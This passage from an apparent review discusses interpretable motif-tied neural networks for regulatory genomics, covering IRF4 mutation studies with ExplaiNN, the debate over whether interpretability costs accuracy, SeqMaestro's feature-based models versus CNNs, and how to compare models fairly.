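Schleussner, Cauchy and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptional reprogramming by mutated IRF4 in lymphoma*, studied a mutation that replaces the amino acid at position 99 of IRF4, in the part that touches DNA. They found it in 3 of 19 cases of Hodgkin lymphoma and in 29 of 486 cases of a related lymphoma. To see what the mutant binds, they used gel-shift tests, in which DNA moves more slowly through a gel when a protein is attached. Separately, they trained ExplaiNN on IRF4 binding data from two Hodgkin cell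 lines, L428, which has the mutation, and KM-H2, which does not.

| Site | Gel tests, normal IRF4 | Gel tests, mutant IRF4 | ExplaiNN, KM-H2 (normal) | ExplaiNN, L428 (mutant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICE1 | Binds | Does not bind | Most important motif | Not found |
| AICE2 | Binds | Binds more strongly | Among the most important | More important than in KM-H2 |
| AICE2 with GAAA reversed to TTTC | Does not bind | Binds | Not found | Found |

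ExplaiNN's results closely match those of the gel tests, and the two have different weaknesses. The cell lines come from different patients and differ in many ways besides IRF4, so ExplaiNN's results alone could not show that the mutation caused the change. The gel tests compared the two proteins under the same conditions, but on short pieces of DNA outside a living cell. L428 has a normal copy of the *IRF4* gene, which may be why ExplaiNN still found ISRE-like motifs in its data even though the mutant can't bind the ISRE.

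ExplaiNN's motifs for L428 also had a vaguer IRF4 half than those for KM-H2, which may mean the mutant accepts more variation there. Further tests supported this. Near the gene *GATA3*, which is unusually active in Hodgkin lymphoma, Schleussner and colleagues found three sites with AP-1 motifs next to imperfect versions of GAAA. In gel tests with AP-1, the mutant bound all three and the normal protein bound none. When they put one of the sites in front of a gene for a light-producing enzyme, the mutant together with AP-1 increased the light, but normal IRF4 did not.

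A different mutation, at position 95, causes a severe inherited immune deficiency. *A multimorphic mutation in IRF4 causes human autosomal dominant combined immunodeficiency* (Fornes, Jia and colleagues) describes it in seven patients from six unrelated families, and a later clinical follow-up, *IRF4 p.T95R combined immunodeficiency* (Stojcic, Manning and colleagues, 2026), covers all ten patients now known. The mutant binds DNA more tightly than normal IRF4, yet it activates the usual genes less and switches on others. Mice with the same mutation made too few antibodies. The review *Human inborn errors of immunity associated with IRF4* (Thouenon and Kracker, 2023) reports that ExplaiNN, trained on binding data from patients' cells, found an ISRE containing GATA and several unusual AICE motifs. These motifs were important for the mutant's binding and counted against binding specific to the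 normal protein. One gene the mutant switches on, *CXCL13*, has unusual AICE sites.

There is good reason to assign the pattern containing GATA to IRF4, because the binding data came from experiments on IRF4 and the pattern appeared with the mutation. A database search might have matched the pattern to the GATA family, a quite different group of proteins.

In the lymphoma study, the older motif finder HOMER, like ExplaiNN, picked out AICE2 and its reversed form in the L428 data, although Schleussner and colleagues consider HOMER poor at distinguishing slightly different versions of a motif. Oriol Fornes, one of ExplaiNN's developers, took part in both IRF4 studies, so no group uninvolved in designing the network has yet repeated this kind of check. The gel and light tests confirm which patterns the mutant protein binds, but they don't test the contributions that ExplaiNN assigned to each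 site in a given sequence.

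## How much accuracy does interpretability cost?

In published comparisons, motif-tied networks are usually within a few percentage points of ordinary CNNs at predicting protein binding and chromatin accessibility, and further behind on enhancer activity. But most of those CNNs were small and took only a few hundred letters of sequence as input. Nobody appears to have tested a motif-tied network against the largest current models, which take hundreds of thousands of letters, so it is unknown how much accuracy motif-tied networks lose relative to the best available predictor.

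A comparison by Saveliev and colleagues suggests that models lose accuracy when they are limited to known motifs, rather than because their features are readable. On the same data, models with ten readable features of any kind predicted about as well as a CNN on most tasks, but models that could use only matches to known motifs were less accurate.

### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Barredo Arrieta, Tabik and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely cited survey, warn that making a model easier to understand can make its decisions worse. They include a tentative plot of model families in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises. They expect this trade-off when the true relationship is complex, the data cover a wide range of cases, and there is enough data to train a complex model. But they agree that a more complex model need not be more accurate when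 the data are well structured and the features are good.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. She criticises a similar drawing from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, because its axes have no units and it is not based on data. She adds that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse.

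One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and processing the data again, so interpretability raised accuracy. Something similar can happen in genomics without an inherently interpretable network. McAnany and colleagues found the cutting bias of the ATAC-seq enzyme by explaining a black-box network after training it.

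She also argues more generally that many models of different forms usually predict about equally well on a finite dataset. These models are called the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it probably contains a readable model. Koo and Eddy's simulations are consistent with this, since two of their networks were almost equally accurate but only one had readable filters.

The argument is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The set of equally good models also tends to shrink as data accumulate, because more data can distinguish models that a small dataset can't. Many models can be equally good on a few hundred HIV strains, but fewer can on a million stretches of DNA.

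### Why raw sequence is a harder case

Rudin makes her strongest claim about structured data with meaningful features. In a table of defendants, the columns are things a person understands, such as age and number of earlier offences. Somebody did the difficult work of choosing these features before any model was trained on the data.

In DNA sequence data, each column holds the letter at one position, and most of these letters mean nothing alone. The model therefore has to build its own features, and restricting it to readable ones may exclude useful ones. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define in computer vision, where the raw input is pixels, but she thinks designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

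A table of weights for each letter at each position can predict well when the sequences are aligned. HIV protease sequences are aligned, and for them a network equivalent to such a table did about as well as a random forest. RNA polymerase pause sites are also aligned, since every sequence has the possible pause at its centre. Saveliev and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the ten most important letter-and-position pairs from a CNN. Its AUROC was 0.936 for pause sites but only 0.610 for the places where a chemical mark first returns on mouse chromatin, because the signal for those places can lie anywhere in the window.

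### Three restrictions in one design

Motif-tied networks usually use only motifs as features, restrict how those motifs can be combined, and read a short stretch of DNA. Designs differ in how strict these limits are.

| Network | Features | How it combines them | Letters read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaiNN | Learned motifs | Sum of separate units | 200 for protein binding |
| tiSFM | Known motifs, lightly refined | Sum, after an interaction layer that ignores distance | 300 |
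| ARGMINN | 8 or 20 learned motifs | Attention layers | 500 |
| Borzoi | Unrestricted | Convolution and attention | About 524,000 |
| AlphaGenome | Unrestricted | Convolution and attention | Up to 1 million |

A motif is just as readable in a long sequence as in a short one, so interpretable models don't strictly need short inputs. But these designs are hard to extend to longer sequences. ExplaiNN's first dense layer has about 2,900 weights per unit for a 200-letter sequence. For a sequence as long as Borzoi's, the pooled output would have about 75,000 numbers, and the layer would need about 7.5 million weights per unit. Puffin avoids this growth by applying the same effect curve at every position.

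Chance matches are also a problem. With a cutoff that lets through one match per 10,000 letters, random DNA of Borzoi's length contains about 50 matches to each motif. A model needs the surrounding sequence to distinguish real matches from chance ones, and a pure sum of motif effects can't use that context. Banning interactions therefore reduces accuracy more when the sequence is long.

Few experiments change just one of these restrictions. Duncan and colleagues came close to testing addition alone when they compared ExplaiNN with Motif DeepSTARR on fly enhancers. The best evidence on the restriction to motifs comes from SeqMaestro.

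### SeqMaestro's comparison with a CNN

SeqMaestro, which appeared in September 2026, turns each sequence into a table of features and fits small models to it instead of a neural network. A person can read these models in full; they include weighted sums, additive curves and decision trees. Some features are letters at fixed positions or counts of short words. Others are short Python functions proposed by the language model GPT-5.4. The fit to the data determines which features stay.

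Saveliev and colleagues compared these models with a CNN on seven datasets, using the same training, validation and test sequences for both. They chose the CNN's size and learning rate by a small search. Three datasets concern eIF4E, a protein that helps start translation, the making of protein from messenger RNA. The task is to predict, from one of three parts of the RNA, which RNAs the cell keeps translating when a drug or other treatment inhibits eIF4E. Two other datasets concern PTBP1, a protein that affects whether the cell includes an exon (a stretch it can keep in the RNA) or skips it. For these, the models receive 100 letters of intron on each side of the exon.

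The table gives AUROC, except in the last row, which gives the share of variance explained. The boosted trees (XGBoost) could use every feature SeqMaestro generated.

| Dataset | SeqMaestro, ten features | CNN | Boosted trees, all features | Linear model, all known motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of a mark on chromatin | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| Polymerase pausing | 0.960 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.882 |
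| eIF4E, before the coding region | 0.615 | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.587 |
| eIF4E, start of the coding region | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| eIF4E, end of the RNA | 0.729 | 0.759 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| PTBP1, direction of its effect | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.720 |
| PTBP1, size of its effect | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.032 |

Saveliev and colleagues count five datasets on which the ten features matched or beat the CNN. The difference was not statistically significant on four of them, and the ten features were clearly better on the fifth, the size of PTBP1's effect. The ten-feature models had 11 to 943 adjustable parameters each.

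The CNN had little training data for some of these tasks. To predict the direction of PTBP1's effect, it fitted 613,249 weights to 618 exons. The test set probably held about 180 exons, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.875 and 0.862 are indistinguishable. The CNN did better on the pausing dataset, which is by far the largest, with almost 500,000 sites. Its AUROC was 0.984 against 0.960 for the ten-feature model, which means that it misranks 1.6% of pairs of one positive and one negative site, while the ten-feature model misranks 4.0%. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues expect a trade-off in this situation, but the CNN also led on the end of the RNA, where there were only 2,390 sequences.

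### Do motifs cost more than readability does?

The linear model in the last column could choose from a library of known motifs, and it kept between 14 and 809 of them, depending on the dataset. It was less accurate than SeqMaestro's ten features on every dataset. The gap was 0.155 for the direction of PTBP1's effect but only 0.003 at the end of the RNA, where ten motifs alone scored slightly higher than SeqMaestro. Both kinds of model are readable, so the difference must come mainly from their features.

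A motif scan counts matches in the introns before and after an exon together, so it misses the effect of position on how PTBP1 acts. PTBP1 binds stretches rich in C and U. When it binds in the intron before an exon, it generally makes the cell skip that exon, and when it binds in the intron after, it often makes the cell include it. Suppose one exon has nine CU pairs before it and two after, and another has two before and nine after. Both total eleven, but the count before minus the count after is +7 for the first and −7 for the second. SeqMaestro's decision tree used this difference, and the share of skipped exons rose from 48% to 79% when CU pairs before the exon outnumbered those after it by more than four.

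For this task, the frequencies of the four nucleotides alone reached an AUROC of 0.74, about as good as the whole motif library. In the coding region of the eIF4E task, the strongest signal was the share of codons (the three-nucleotide units that encode amino acids) ending in G or C, which alone reached an AUROC of 0.82. A motif scan does not track where codons begin.

The test is therefore strong evidence that counting motifs without their positions loses accuracy. It is weaker evidence against motif-tied networks, because most of them keep some positional information, as ExplaiNN does in its dense layers and CMKN does with its anchors. Their filters can also learn to respond to composition. None of the seven tasks involved predicting protein binding or open chromatin, where motifs should suit the problem best. On the closest task, predicting the return of a chromatin mark, the motif library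 trailed SeqMaestro by only 0.024.

To check whether GPT-5.4 was simply recalling the answers, Saveliev and colleagues repeated the PTBP1 task without telling it which protein was involved. The best ten-feature model scored 0.878, the same as the best one from a run with the name, and only 6 of 3,569 proposed features mentioned a protein like PTBP1. Four other language models also proposed useful features. GPT-5.4's general knowledge of splicing may help explain why it proposes good features, but held-out exons are still a fair test of them.

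A wider vocabulary of features can also make it harder to tell which proteins are involved. "CU pairs before the exon minus CU pairs after it" is easy to understand, but it doesn't identify a protein. Several features that SeqMaestro found in another task were so short that Saveliev and colleagues couldn't assign them to any family of transcription factors. A biologist who wants to know which protein to study next may prefer a slightly less accurate model built from motifs.

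Work on ordinary networks also suggests that the features extracted by the first layers matter most for accuracy. *Early feature extraction drives model performance in high-resolution chromatin accessibility prediction* (2026) reports that CNNs, dilated CNNs (whose filters skip positions to cover more sequence), recurrent networks and transformers all became about equally accurate when given the same improved first layers, borrowed from computer vision. Motif-tied designs constrain the first layers most tightly. But the improved layers are flexible and hard to interpret, and the result doesn't show how much less accurate a network with a layer of whole-motif filters would be.

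### Is regulation mostly additive?

Much of the case for additive models is that some purely additive ones predict well. ExplaiNN nearly matched deeper networks on protein binding and chromatin accessibility, and Puffin explained transcription initiation at most human promoters with a sum of position-dependent effects. In SeqMaestro's comparison, the best model for predicting the direction of PTBP1's effect was additive and had 305 parameters. Boosted trees, which can combine features freely, scored below the ten-feature models on five of the seven datasets, even with every feature available.

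Those last results are weaker evidence about motifs than they seem, because a single feature can contain an interaction. In a task that compared brain and limb tissue, one of SeqMaestro's features counted pairs of TAAT-like sites 10 to 30 letters apart. A weighted sum that includes this feature is not additive in motifs, even though it is additive in its features, because a TAAT site adds to the count only if another lies at that distance.

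The evidence against simply adding up motif effects comes mostly from particular kinds of sequence. ExplaiNN fell clearly behind on fly enhancers, tiSFM improved when its designers added an interaction layer, and IRF4 binds some sites only together with AP-1. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* (2025) points out more generally that a list of over-represented motifs leaves out how their strength, arrangement and surroundings affect what an assay measures. *TIANA* (2024) introduces an attention network to infer which transcription factors cooperate. Its results support the idea that factors cooperate, but they don't show how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring this.

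Both sides can be right, because interactions between motifs may be decisive at some enhancers and still add little to accuracy averaged over the genome, where a few strong motifs account for much of what a model can predict. The data may also hide interactions. According to Nagai and colleagues, genome-wide experiments cover a narrow and biased part of all possible sequences, and experiments that change one letter at a time mainly reveal additive effects. An additive model can therefore do well on natural DNA and fail on a new combination of motifs.

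A direct test would measure sequences with neither motif, with each motif alone, and with both. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers can measure the activity of thousands of designed sequences at once. If *f* is the measured activity, the interaction on a logarithmic scale is

$$I=\log_2 f(AB)-\log_2 f(A)-\log_2 f(B)+\log_2 f(0)$$

Suppose the activity is 1 with neither motif, 3 with A alone and 2 with B alone. If it is 6 with both, *I* is 0 and the effects multiply. If it is 12, *I* is 1, meaning the pair is twice as active as the separate effects predict. An assay that can't register activity above 8 would reduce that *I* to 0.42. Nagai and colleagues add that libraries built around known motifs can test only known mechanisms.

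### Models that read long stretches of DNA

The papers that introduced CMKN, ExplaiNN, tiSFM, SAM and ARGMINN do not compare them with Borzoi or AlphaGenome, and there seems to be no later comparison. The ARGMINN paper uses Borzoi only to evaluate the DNA sequences it designed. The closest test is in the SAM paper, where the network whose units are tied to named proteins was less accurate than SpliceAI, which uses a 10,000-letter window.

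Saveliev and colleagues give a rough idea of the gap, though they used SeqMaestro rather than a motif-tied network. They collected 8,684 stretches of open DNA from embryos, half of them open in the brain and half in the limbs, and matched the two groups for their share of G and C and for the letter pair CG, so composition was little help in telling them apart. From 256 letters of sequence, a model with ten features reached an AUROC of 0.742, and its features for the brain resembled the motifs of two families of transcription factors, homeodomain and SOX.

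They then used AlphaGenome to predict 1,617 protein-binding signals for each stretch, from 16,384 letters, and fitted a classifier to those predictions. The classifier reached 0.949 with all the signals and 0.888 with the best ten. Input length alone doesn't explain this gap, since AlphaGenome had also learned from thousands of other experiments. None of the ten signals was for a homeodomain or SOX protein, and some were for proteins that nearly every cell has, such as RNA polymerase II, so the more accurate model gave a poorer clue to what makes brain DNA different.

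Another of their tests helps separate the effect of readability from the other causes of lost accuracy. They trained models to reproduce one of AlphaGenome's predicted signals from the central 256 letters. Ten readable features explained 17.0% of the variance, while boosted trees with every candidate feature explained 19.8%, so readability reduced the variance explained by about three percentage points. Neither model explained the other 80%, either because it depended on letters outside the window or because nobody had proposed the right feature.

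How much the length of the input sequence matters depends on the task. Nagai and colleagues note that specialist networks often predict well on data similar to their training data. One example is ChromBPNet, which is trained on a single accessibility experiment and takes about 2,000 letters of DNA as input. For gene expression, the relevant enhancers can be hundreds of thousands of letters away from the gene. Most motif-tied networks predict only binding, accessibility and other local signals, for which a short window probably reduces accuracy least.

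### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of accuracy requires the models to use the same data, including the same negative examples. *A comprehensive benchmark and guide for sequence-function interpretable deep learning models*, a 2025 preprint, describes tests of several networks and DNA language models on 369 ATAC-seq datasets. Naturally inactive DNA worked better as negative examples than synthetic sequences, and single-cell data called for specialised models. Different designs and interpretability methods suited different situations, so no single figure for the accuracy lost to interpretability is likely to hold across tasks.

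A fair comparison also requires tuning both models with equal effort. The review by Nagai and colleagues, published in *Nature Genetics* in July 2026, covers this problem in detail. A carefully tuned CNN matches a transformer in some settings, so beating a poorly tuned CNN is weak evidence that a readable network is accurate. Likewise, a motif-tied network that scores lower after a brief hyperparameter search may do as well with more tuning.

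*A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* (2024) compared models that competing teams trained on the same millions of random promoter sequences, with activity measured in yeast. The organisers then divided the three best models into interchangeable parts and tested every combination, which produced better models than the originals. Researchers could use the same scheme to measure how much a layer with one motif per filter reduces accuracy, by swapping in that layer and keeping everything else fixed.

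A network's accuracy varies between training runs, and most of the gaps in this field are small enough for that to matter. Suppose two networks each have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between runs. The difference between single runs of the two then has a standard error of 1 point, and averaging ten runs of each reduces it to 0.3. Keeping the best of three runs, as was done for ARGMINN, would add 0.6 points to a network's accuracy on average. If the standard deviation were 0.2, it would add less than 0.2 points.

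Researchers usually hold out whole chromosomes for testing, but similar sequences occur on different chromosomes, so a network can score well on test sequences that closely resemble its training data. A flexible network is probably better at memorising such sequences, which would exaggerate the accuracy lost to interpretability. Nagai and colleagues suggest also comparing how much data each design needs. A motif constraint should help most when data are scarce, and training both networks on 1%, 10% and all of the data would show roughly how much data it takes for that benefit to end.

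Accuracy on held-out DNA is a proxy for what most users want. *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for the prediction of non-coding variant effects* (Kathail, Bajwa and Ioannidis, 2024) reviews one of the main uses, predicting the effects of genetic variants outside protein-coding DNA. A model that scores well on held-out DNA may still predict these effects poorly, and the ranking of models may change, as it did when Tseng and colleagues tested ARGMINN on variants.

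New cell types are harder still, because a model that takes only DNA as input makes the same prediction for a sequence in every cell, although the proteins present differ. If a unit is named for the protein that binds its motif, a researcher can check whether the new cell makes that protein and discount the unit if it doesn't. Interpretability might therefore improve accuracy here, but an experiment is needed to confirm this.
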